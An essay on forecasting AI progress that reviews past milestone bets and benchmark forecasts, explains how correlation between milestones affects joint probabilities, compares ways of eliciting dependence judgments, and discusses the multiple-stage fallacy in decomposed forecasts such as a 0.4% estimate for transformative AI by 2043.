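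Less than three months after the offer, a Google model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. The earlier record had come from GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were routine and some were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software. He concluded that the test was easier than he had believed, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet.

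Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 because he expected to lose, though he did not think he had lost yet. OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Besiroglu conceded in December. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones.

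A commenter who looked back at the bet said that all four test and competition milestones had been reached by the deadline, but the dishes and Tesla milestones had not. The last of the four was the IMO gold medal, in July 2025. The commenter did not mention the training run, which no longer needed a ruling after the concessions.

### Progress and misjudgment

Barnett's two reasons correspond to two sources of dependence between milestones. Many milestones arrive early if AI as a whole advances faster than expected. Many also arrive earlier than forecast if the forecaster repeatedly overestimates how hard tasks are, even if AI advances as expected.

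The two sources of dependence call for different updates. If a model breaks the MATH record because AI has become much better at reasoning, a forecaster should also raise the chances of the Olympiad medal and the coding test, even if they had studied both carefully. If the record falls because the problems were easier than their reputation suggested, the forecaster should mainly reconsider other tests known only by reputation. Barnett and Besiroglu's list included several of these. Reading sample questions would have reduced the dependence that comes from misjudging difficulty, but not the dependence that comes from better reasoning.

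Forecasters can also carry a misjudgment into their corrections. In his retrospective, Barnett decided that the Tesla item, like the tests, had been too easy, but it was one of the two milestones that had not been reached.

The split between tests and physical tasks was foreseeable. In 2022, the writer whose post prompted the bet replied that driving and handling objects involve control problems that seem unrelated to symbolic intelligence. They thought only two of the seven events, the MMLU and APPS scores, were likely in the future the post described. Six outcomes are too few to estimate a correlation, but this pattern fits a model with separate factors for digital and physical milestones better than one with a single strong factor.

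Barnett and Besiroglu lost the bet because they had set the individual probabilities too low, not because they failed to allow for dependence, which should have helped them. If the seven events were equally likely and independent, an even bet would imply a chance of about 23% for each. With the same individual chances and an outcome correlation of 0.3, the beta-binomial model gives them a 60% chance of winning rather than 50%, because the events would more often all fail together.

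### Did other forecasts miss in the same direction?

The clearest case of shared misses comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and others superforecasters (generalists with strong track records). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results for MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the IMO gold medal. AI did better than they expected on all four. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%, respectively, and experts had given 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%.

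If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' about 1 in 500. With the strongest possible dependence, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest individual probability in each group, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Strong dependence makes the result much less surprising but still unlikely, so the individual probabilities were probably too low as well. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world achieved.

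Two other sets of benchmark forecasts are less one-sided. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The figures below are the crowd forecast for Steinhardt's benchmarks and the median forecast for the survey's.

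| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **June 2022** | | |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| **End of 2025** | | |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
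| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Seven of the nine results were above the forecast, but nine coin flips would give at least seven heads 9% of the time, and two of the misses in 2025 were tiny. The respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because AI companies work hard to raise their scores on it. They also underestimated scores on Cybench, and some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

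Whether a forecast proves too optimistic or too pessimistic can depend on the exact day it resolves. The 2022 forecasts for MATH were far too pessimistic because Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day they resolved. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecasts would have been too optimistic.

The same results can also surprise some forecasters much more than others. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, including his own, which he had made after seeing the first results. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above it. The forecasters he had originally commissioned were again far too low on MMLU.

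Forecasts made in 2026 have so far underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey of software task lengths, the public's median forecast for the end of the year was three hours. By May, AI had passed that and was close to the medians for experts and superforecasters.

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions in January 2026, two in each of five areas. In each area she gave an easier task an 80% chance by the end of the year and a harder one 20%, so she expected five successes. She scored them in mid-August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026):

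- In mathematics, AI solved the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO. Whether it could write a publishable paper from scratch was ambiguous, because it had proved new results but might not explain them well enough.
- In playing games, AI finished a Pokémon game but fell short of a strong human player at Slay the Spire, a card game.
- In designing games, AI could probably make a simple visual novel, though not an excellent one.
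- In video, neither a coherent four-minute film nor one of festival quality had clearly appeared, but she thought the shorter one was on track.
- In logistics, it was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from organising a wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. No area was clearly behind, which suggests that she underestimated progress across all of them. But a mid-year count can't confirm this, because it includes tasks that arrived early and can't yet show which will be late. She also acknowledges that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Some of the correlation between tasks is built into her list, since an AI that can make a festival-quality film can almost certainly make a coherent short one.

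*2025 in AI predictions* found, by contrast, that most notable public predictions about 2025 expected too much progress. It lists a best score of 37.2% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where one prediction was 75%. The sample is skewed, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such predictions in public, but it does show that forecasters can't assume milestones will only surprise them by arriving early.

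### One total near its expected value

Some sets of forecasts get the total number of milestones about right but miss badly on individual ones. In February 2023, a reviewer estimated that experts' answers to the 2016 survey implied AI would manage about 9 of 32 tasks by then, and judged that it had managed 10. Six of the ten came early, since the experts' median date for each was about ten years after the survey. These included writing Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. AI had not managed to fold laundry or play three games, including Angry Birds, although the median dates for all four tasks had passed.

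The total was close to the forecast because early arrivals in language and coding made up for late ones in games and robotics. Within each group, most surprises were in the same direction. Someone who estimated dependence from the total alone would miss this pattern and its effect on a list of only language tasks.

Forecasting errors cancelled out in the same way in a Metaculus tournament. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports no bias when all the questions are pooled, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

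Even without such groups, a single total close to the expected number is only weak evidence that milestones are independent. If ten milestones each have a 50% chance, the probability that AI reaches exactly five is 24.6% if they are independent and 9.1% if their latent correlation is 0.5. Someone who began by thinking these two cases equally likely and then saw exactly five reached should put 73% on independence, which still leaves a 27% chance that the correlation is 0.5.

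A total of ten would be much more informative, because it is 93 times as likely with the latent correlation of 0.5 as without it. But that total could also occur because the forecaster set every probability too low. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because all of its milestones share one deadline and therefore one value of the common factor. To learn how widely the common factor varies, a forecaster needs results from many separate periods.

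### Compute, money and methods

Looking at what causes progress can partly make up for this lack of data. New methods are a shared cause that can quickly improve several capabilities. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, the record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%, and the record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 71.7%. The best score on RE-Bench barely moved, from 0.60 to 0.61. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's FrontierMath score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents raised their forecasts, and the final median of 40% almost matched the result. The final median's apparent accuracy hides a large surprise that affected mathematics and software at the same time.

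Training bigger models on more data can also raise several scores at once. By June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training in step-by-step mathematics held the record on MATH. Steinhardt attributes most of the MMLU gain to scale, but thinks the step-by-step training also contributed a good deal to the gain on MATH. A delay to GPT-4 would therefore have held back both scores, while a failure of the mathematical training would have affected only the MATH score.

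Investment pays for computing power and researchers, but a surprise in spending or revenue doesn't necessarily mean a matching surprise in capabilities. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, yet the same respondents' forecasts for several benchmarks were close. In the Metaculus tournament, computing power grew more slowly than forecasters expected while benchmark scores rose faster, so extra computing power can't fully explain the faster progress.

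Whether a shared advance reaches a particular milestone also depends on luck. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its medal-winning system used general-purpose techniques rather than methods built for the Olympiad. If so, the medal is evidence of wider progress. However, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both companies' systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, the same systems could have missed gold.

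New methods also help some kinds of task more than others. The fast progress that Redwood Research expects on easily checked software should help more with the bug-free code and formal proofs on the Marcus–Brundage list than with the novels and screenplays. The results from 2025 are consistent with that. The Olympiad gold medals came that year, and the record on FrontierMath rose from 24% to 40.7%. Yet *2025 in AI predictions* judged that Marcus was right that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and that AI could perhaps do one, reading comprehension.

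## Asking forecasters for joint probabilities

There are too few past surprises to determine how closely the milestones on a list are linked, so a joint forecast also needs judgement. A forecaster can state that judgement as the chance of one milestone given another, as a correlation, as the chance that two milestones both arrive early or both arrive late, or as a full probability distribution over the number of milestones reached. Under a given model, these answers can be converted into one another, but people find some of the questions much harder than others and contradict themselves more often on some.

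### Four ways to state one belief

Suppose milestones A and B each have a 50% chance by the deadline, and their hidden scores follow the one-factor Gaussian model with latent correlation ρ. Then

P(B given A) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. An answer of two thirds implies a ρ of 0.5, because arcsin(0.5) is π/6.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The outcome can be represented by a random point on a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. AI reaches A if the point lies on a given side of one line through the centre, and B if it lies on a given side of a second line through the centre. The cosine of the angle between the lines is ρ. When ρ is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, and the directions in which AI reaches both milestones span 180 − 60 = 120 degrees, so the joint probability is one third. Dividing this by the 50% chance of A gives a two-thirds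 chance of B given A.

The question about early and late arrival gives the same number, two thirds, because AI reaches both milestones a third of the time and neither a third of the time. This question also works for milestones that are far from 50% likely by the deadline, because the forecaster can compare each arrival date with the median date for that milestone. Someone who expects the Pulitzer-calibre books around 2029 and the Nobel-calibre discoveries around 2032 would estimate the chance that both arrive before those dates or both arrive after them. In their review of the field, *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017) argue that this measure deserves more use.

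A direct estimate is useful only if the forecaster knows which correlation to estimate. A correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes is equivalent to a correlation of 0.71 between the hidden scores behind them, so someone who answers "0.5" about the outcomes is describing a stronger link than someone who answers "0.5" about the scores.

| Chance of B given A | Latent correlation | Outcome correlation | At least 8 of 10 such milestones |
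|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 5.5% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first step matters most. Raising the conditional probability from 50% to 60% nearly quadruples the chance of reaching eight.

The last column requires a model, since answers about pairs leave larger groups open. A full count distribution doesn't have that gap, because the forecaster states the chance of every total from 0 to 10 and can read off any threshold. It also implies an average outcome correlation. If all n milestones have the same probability p, rearranging the variance formula gives

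r = [variance / (np(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1).

A forecaster's distribution over the total number of milestones doesn't show which milestones they think are linked, so it is hard to revise when one is reached.

The simple conversion fails when the milestones' individual probabilities aren't 50%. With a latent correlation of 0.5, reaching one milestone raises the other's chance to only 32% if each had a 10% chance, compared with 67% if each had a 50% chance. A conditional probability of 32% can therefore indicate as strong a link as one of 67%. The individual probabilities also limit the conditional probability, since P(B given A) can't exceed P(B)/P(A). If A has a 50% chance and B has a 20% chance, any answer above 40% contradicts those probabilities.

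### How accurately people answer

In a pilot study in November 1997, Clemen and Reilly (1999) asked 58 business students about the monthly returns of three pairs of investments. The actual correlations were 0.95 between two stock indices, 0.74 between the carmaker Chrysler and an index of car companies, and 0.17 between Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly. The students saw how each return varied on its own, but they did not see the two returns in each pair plotted together.

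The students answered each question in three forms. First, they estimated the correlation directly. Second, they estimated a concordance probability, the chance that if the first return is higher in one month than in another, the second is too. Third, they were given one return's rank in its own distribution and estimated where the other would rank. After conversion to correlations, the average errors were 0.24, 0.25 and 0.24. The students underestimated the two strong correlations in every form, and estimated the 0.95 correlation at about 0.8. They found the direct estimate somewhat easier than the other two.

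Errors of that size matter for a threshold question. Suppose ten milestones each have a 50% chance of being reached and the right latent correlation is 0.5. A forecaster whose correlation estimate is off by 0.25 will put the chance of reaching at least eight at 18% or 36% instead of 27%.

In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six methods in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, and the pairs of variables included height and weight as well as stocks and indices. Direct estimates of the correlation were the most accurate, varied the least and seemed easiest to the participants. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for coherence. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied mathematically impossible correlations.

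A smaller study suggests that knowledge of the subject can matter as much as the form of the question. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked nine graduate students and five researchers at Delft about sulphur dioxide from power stations and fine particles in the air over Alabama. One dataset reflected real measurements, while the other had altered correlations, one of them negative. Each half of the group gave conditional probabilities for one dataset and correlations, or ratios between correlations, for the other.

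| Average error | Real relationships | Altered relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations and their ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Only the value of 0.23 differed significantly from the others. The direct method's advantage therefore nearly disappeared where the relationships made no physical sense. Even its advantage on the real data is uncertain evidence for the method, because different people gave the two sets of answers.

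In the same experiment, participants who were good at stating their uncertainty about single quantities were not reliably good at estimating dependence. This is a reason not to choose experts by their ordinary track record, since a forecaster with an excellent record on separate AI questions may still misjudge how those questions are linked. Errors also tended to grow as participants had to consider more conditions at once, though the pattern was clear in only one of the four cases. Asking for the chance of a tenth milestone given the outcomes of the other nine is unlikely to work well.

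Researchers disagree about how far to trust direct estimates. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 experiment as showing that people with statistical training can judge a correlation from a scatterplot reasonably well, while Werner and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that even trained statisticians struggle. Werner and colleagues also note that most tests of direct estimation used simple relationships such as height and weight. People can learn that relationship from the thousands of adults they have seen, whereas forecasters have no repeated outcomes from which to learn how AI milestones at the end of 2027 are correlated.

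Clemen and Reilly also note that, for concordance probabilities, it is natural to compare two randomly chosen men, but a question about an endangered species of tree frog would require the expert to imagine two separate populations, each with its own climate. A forecaster of AI milestones would similarly have to imagine two independent versions of the next few years. The experiments therefore support direct estimates better for familiar quantities than for a list like Marcus and Brundage's.

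On Metaculus, 18 people directly forecast the correlation of progress across AI subfields in 2021–2025, with a median of 0.16. For ten milestones that each have a 50% chance, with a latent correlation of 0.16 between them, the chance of reaching at least eight would be 14%, about half the chance at a correlation of 0.5. But a correlation between subfields within one five-year period can leave out the uncertainty about how fast AI as a whole will advance in that period, and that uncertainty links milestones most. The median is better read as a sign that a few forecasters expected subfields to advance unevenly.

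### Making the questions easier

Forecasters can also describe dependence in words instead of numbers. Clemen and colleagues tried a seven-point scale from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, where each step above the midpoint added 1/3 to the correlation. It did well on both accuracy and coherence. The difficulty is choosing how strong a dependence each word stands for. Analysts who study human error use a scale on which P(B given A) = [1 + K × P(B)]/(K + 1), where K is 1 for "high" dependence, 6 for "medium" and 19 for "low". For two 50% milestones, these give latent correlations of 0.71, 0.22 and 0.08, so "medium" dependence is weaker than one step above the midpoint on Clemen and colleagues' scale.

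Another approach is to go through causes. Werner and colleagues describe a method that actuaries found easy, in which the expert lists the possible reasons for one extreme outcome, judges how likely each reason is, and then judges how likely each would be to produce the other outcome. Suppose AI converts mathematical proofs sooner than expected. A forecaster might give a 60% chance that the reason is a general advance in reasoning and 40% that it is heavy spending on mathematics. If the Pulitzer-calibre books have a 50% chance after a general advance and 20% after the spending, their chance given the proofs is

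0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%.

Asking forecasters to list possible causes makes them say why the milestones are linked, and "deep" and "contingent" accounts of AI progress differ on that reason. The method works only if the listed causes cover the likely cases and don't overlap.

People also seem to judge dependence by counting how often outcomes match. Ungeheuer and Weber (2017), in *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, found that participants judged how often two investments moved together rather than how strongly they were correlated. Counting is harmless for two milestones that each have a 50% probability, because the share of matching outcomes determines the correlation, but it is misleading when each has a 90% probability. Outcomes then match 82% of the time if the milestones are independent and 86% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.5, so someone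 who counts matches will see a strong link in both cases and hardly any difference between them.

People may account for correlation better when they see sample outcomes than when they see probabilities. *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, by Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer, reports experiments in which participants who read a description of the joint probabilities of two investments ignored the correlation when choosing between them, while participants who drew sample outcomes took it into account. For AI milestones, an analyst could simulate, say, 30 versions of the end of 2027, each with its own list of milestones reached and missed, and let the forecaster adjust ρ until the collection looks plausible. Clemen and Reilly similarly recommend turning an expert's stated correlation into a scatterplot or a concordance probability and asking the expert whether it still looks right.

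Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging correlation estimates across experts, or across several methods used by one expert, improved accuracy, though each added estimate helped less than the one before. A group of forecasters could each give a correlation and a same-side probability, convert both to ρ, and average all the results.

### Conditional questions

A forecasting platform can collect conditional probabilities by asking two questions: how likely is AI to reach milestone B if it reaches milestone A, and how likely is it to reach B if it does not reach A? The platform cancels the question whose condition turns out to be false and scores the other.

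Forecasters' conditional probabilities must be consistent with their unconditional ones. Suppose they give milestone A a 10% chance, and milestone B a 60% chance if A happens and 25% if it doesn't. The overall chance of B is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 25% = 28.5%. If they put B at 40% in a separate question, at least one of the four forecasts is wrong. The first three forecasts also imply that the chance of A given B is 6/28.5, or about 21%, which people easily confuse with the 60% chance of B given A.

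Conditional questions work poorly when the condition is unlikely. In the example, the platform will cancel the "if A happens" question nine times out of ten, and then nobody will find out whether 60% was a good forecast. Unlikely conditions often matter most for estimating the chance of reaching a high number of milestones, because unlikely milestones tend to be reached together if AI progress is fast. In a market, traders also have little reason to correct the price. A trader who knows that a $1 contract is underpriced by 10 cents expects to gain 10 cents if the trade stands, but only 1 cent after accounting for the 90% chance of cancellation, and the money may be tied up for years.

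The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of milestones. Ten milestones make 45 pairs, and each pair needs at least two conditional forecasts, the probability of one milestone if the other is reached and if it isn't, for a total of 90. If few people answer each question, some forecasts will be months out of date when others are updated.

Another design needs fewer forecasts because it conditions every milestone on one measure of overall progress, such as whether the Epoch Capabilities Index passes a stated level by the deadline. It takes 20 conditional forecasts and one unconditional forecast. If the level is near the forecasters' median, each set of conditional forecasts has about an even chance of being scored. The result is a scenario mixture with two scenarios, so it shares the weakness of treating the milestones as independent within each scenario.

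### Combinatorial markets

A combinatorial prediction market handles all the combinations at once. For ten milestones it keeps a price for each of the 1,024 possible outcomes, and traders can bet on any statement about them, such as "at least eight" or "the screenplays, given the books". The economist Robin Hanson devised a widely used pricing rule for such markets. An automated market maker sells contracts that pay $1 if outcome i occurs, and after it has sold qᵢ of each contract the price is

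priceᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b),

where b sets how much money it takes to move a price. The prices always add up to $1. Every other probability is a sum or ratio of these prices, so the components, the conditionals and the count can't contradict one another.

Suppose market prices imply a 50% chance of the books and an independent 40% chance of the screenplays. A trader who thinks the books would raise the chance of the screenplays to 70% buys the outcome with both and sells the outcome with the books alone, until the price of the screenplays given the books reaches 70%. Under Hanson's rule, this leaves the chance of the books at 50% but raises the overall chance of the screenplays to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%. A trader who still believes the overall chance is 40% must also bet the chance of the screenplays without the books down to 10%.

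Prices can be coherent without reflecting any information about how milestones are correlated. A market on combinations of milestones usually starts with every combination equally likely, which makes the milestones independent. Bets on single milestones change their prices but leave them independent of one another. If every trader bets only on single milestones, the market will price the count as though there were no common factor, even if nobody believes that. An observer can't tell whether traders considered a link between milestones and rejected it or never considered it.

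The main obstacle is a shortage of people who have an opinion about the links between milestones and enough reason to trade on it. The subsidy is less of a problem, because a market maker that starts from equal prices can lose at most b × ln(1,024) on a joint market for ten milestones, exactly as much as on ten separate markets with the same b. Computation becomes harder as the list grows, since 30 milestones have over a billion combinations, and designers may then have to restrict which links people can trade.

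### The correlation implied by Marcus's five tasks

If forecasters have given probabilities both for individual milestones and for how many will be reached, we can infer the correlation between the milestones. Metaculus has such forecasts for the five tasks that Marcus proposed to Musk in 2022. AI would have to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form. Marcus offered to bet that AI would do fewer than three of these by 2029, so he loses if the answer to "more than two before 2030" is yes.

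In October 2024, the Metaculus forecast was 99% for the film milestone and 83% for the proofs milestone. On the page for Matthew_Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, 296 forecasters gave the cook milestone 27%, and a list of related questions showed 88% for the code milestone. In December, 402 forecasters gave 99% on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*. The forecast for the "more than two" question was 96% in October, December and January 2025.

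The October figures, with 99% for the novel, add up to an expected count of 3.96. For a forecaster who accepts them, the chances of reaching at least one, two, three, four and five tasks must also add up to 3.96. The first two chances can be at most 100% each and the third is 96%, so the chances of at least four and of all five must add up to at least 100%. The chance of all five is at most 27%, because it can't exceed the chance of the cook task alone, so the chance of at least four must be 73% or more.

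The component probabilities allow any value from 86% to 100% for "more than two", so 96% is consistent with them. The probability would be 98.1% if the tasks were independent, and 88% if they were completely dependent and succeeded in order of difficulty. In the one-factor Gaussian model, a latent correlation of about 0.26 produces 96%.

That figure is sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. Metaculus rounds to whole percentages, so 96% could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, which alone allows a correlation from about 0.2 to 0.3. The forecasts for individual milestones also changed while the forecast for the count did not. The proofs forecast rose to 90% by December, and the code forecast was 95% by September 2025, as listed beside a related question, *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (LordNPython, 2023). The table shows how the implied correlation changes as each newer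 figure replaces the older one, with "more than two" held at 96%.

| Component forecasts | Expected count | "More than two" if independent | Latent correlation implied by 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3.96 | 98.1% | 0.26 |
| Proofs raised to 90% | 4.03 | 98.8% | 0.44 |
| Code also raised to 95% | 4.10 | 99.4% | about 0.8 |

Different people answer each question, and few of them bother to move a forecast from 96% to 97%. This is a more plausible explanation for the first change than forecasters coming to see the tasks as so much more closely linked. The last row combines forecasts from different dates and illustrates the risk of doing so.

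The threshold is also a poor choice for measuring dependence. Two of the tasks were almost certain to succeed, so the count question mostly depended on whether at least one of the other three would. Going from independence to complete dependence changed the October answer by only ten percentage points. With ten milestones that each have a 50% chance and a threshold of eight, the same change is about 45 points, so a rounding error matters much less.

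A single forecast can fit more than one correlation. If ten milestones each have an 85% chance, the chance of reaching at least eight first falls and then rises as the correlation increases, so a forecast of 80% fits both a fairly weak correlation and a very strong one. Asking about a second threshold, such as all ten, would show which one the forecasters had in mind, because the chance of reaching all ten rises steadily from 20% under independence to 85% under perfect correlation.

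## How decomposed forecasts go wrong

Faced with a large, unfamiliar event, forecasters often split it into parts, estimate each part and combine the estimates. This produces a decomposed forecast. If the event requires A, B and C, the chain rule of probability gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The rule is always true, and is the same one that gave the chance of both the books and the screenplays, extended to a third event. A decomposed forecast can still be far off if its probabilities are wrong or if the event doesn't require every part.

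### Treating the steps as independent

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written when Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets implied 74%.

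A candidate who gets through four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be above 50%. The beta-binomial model with both parameters set to 1 shows how large this effect can be. Each stage alone still has a 50% chance, but every success raises the chance of the next, so the chance of passing all six is 1/7, or 14%, rather than the 1.6% it would be if the stages were independent. After he passes four, his chance of passing the last two is 5/6 × 6/7, or 71%. The close match with the markets is partly luck, because nothing about the primaries requires those parameters.

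When a single success is enough, assuming independence makes the forecast too high instead. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, gave each AI model four attempts at each of 69 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts. At that rate, four independent attempts would solve 56% of the tasks at least once, but the model solved only 31.9%. Some tasks are much harder than others, so a model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

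### Imagining that the earlier steps succeeded

Forecasters who know that the probabilities should be conditional may still adjust them too little. Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine the early steps succeeding don't change their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen. The middle column of the table shows the effect on the six stages when the forecaster raises each probability only half as far as the beta-binomial model requires.

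| Stage, given success in all earlier ones | No adjustment | Half the adjustment | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| All six | 1.6% | 5.4% | 14% |

The figures in the middle column all look reasonable, and none is more than 18 percentage points too low, but their product is little more than a third of the right answer.

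A comment added to Yudkowsky's post shows why full adjustment is difficult. It discusses an estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, will work. The estimate implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. The forecaster would have needed to look for explanations like this for each of about 30 probabilities.

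### Avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1

Ten steps at 80% each give the event a probability of 11%. At 90% each they give 35%, and at 95% they give 60%. A forecaster who thinks the event is as likely as not must therefore give the steps an average of about 93%, and making ten estimates that high may feel reckless. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to choose middling probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. He points out that the markets' 74% for Trump must have corresponded to about 90% for one of the last two stages and 80% for the other. He thinks such figures would have sounded overconfident without the markets.

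The same habit inflates the forecast when any one of many events would be enough. If something can happen in ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the total probability is just under 10%. A forecaster who never goes below 5% will assign 5% to each and get a total of about 40%.

Overly cautious probabilities can make the forecast chance of reaching a threshold too high or too low, depending on the list. Suppose six milestones really have a 95% chance each, four have 5%, and all are independent. The chance of reaching at least eight is 1.0%. A cautious forecaster who gives the easy ones 80% and the hard ones 20% will get 5.8%. Lowering the probabilities of the easy milestones reduces the result, but the inflated chance of reaching two or more hard ones raises it by more. If all ten milestones really have a 95% chance, lowering each to 80% cuts the chance of at least eight from 99% to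 68%.

### Missing routes and convenient steps

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance that all of the steps happen, which is the chance of the outcome only if the outcome requires all of them. Suppose a step has a 40% chance of happening, but engineers could find a way around it half of the time it fails. The step then blocks the outcome only 30% of the time, so the forecaster should multiply by 70%, not 40%.

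Threshold questions make this mistake easy. A forecaster might picture eight particular tasks that AI will manage and estimate the chance that those eight succeed. With ten independent milestones at 50% each, the chance that a particular eight all succeed is 1 in 256. The chance of at least eight successes is 14 times as high, because any of 45 different sets of eight would meet the threshold.

The answer can also depend on how finely the forecast is divided into steps. Five steps at 80% each give 33%. If someone splits each step in two and gives every half 80% again, the answer falls to 11%. To keep it at 33%, each half would need about 89%. A sceptic who wants a low number has a reason to keep splitting, and an honest forecaster can do this by accident. Jeff Kaufman, who made the cryonics estimate, found that an early version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up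 to a 75% chance of failing for unlisted reasons.

### Is it a fallacy?

Yudkowsky called it the multiple-stage fallacy when someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He advised people never to reason this way, and cited Kaufman's cryonics estimate as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps going well. He said he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest, and that he wasn't looking for a low number because he had decided in advance how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up. But he accepted that it is very hard to reason as though the early steps had really happened, and called this a reason to take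 such forecasts less seriously.

Kaufman is right that the product is correct however many steps there are, if every probability is properly conditional and every step is necessary. Yudkowsky's remaining claim is that the probabilities people supply are usually too low. As Kaufman noted, Yudkowsky supported this with only two examples, one of them a cryonics forecast whose outcome nobody knows. Two examples chosen by a critic can't show how often staged forecasts fail. There is still good reason to expect errors in one direction when the steps share a common factor, because every incomplete adjustment for the success of earlier steps lowers the product.

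### A 0.4% forecast for 2043

The best-known staged forecast about AI came from an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. In their view, this requires large-scale deployment, including robots for physical work. Each probability below assumes that the steps listed before it have succeeded.

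| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
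| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
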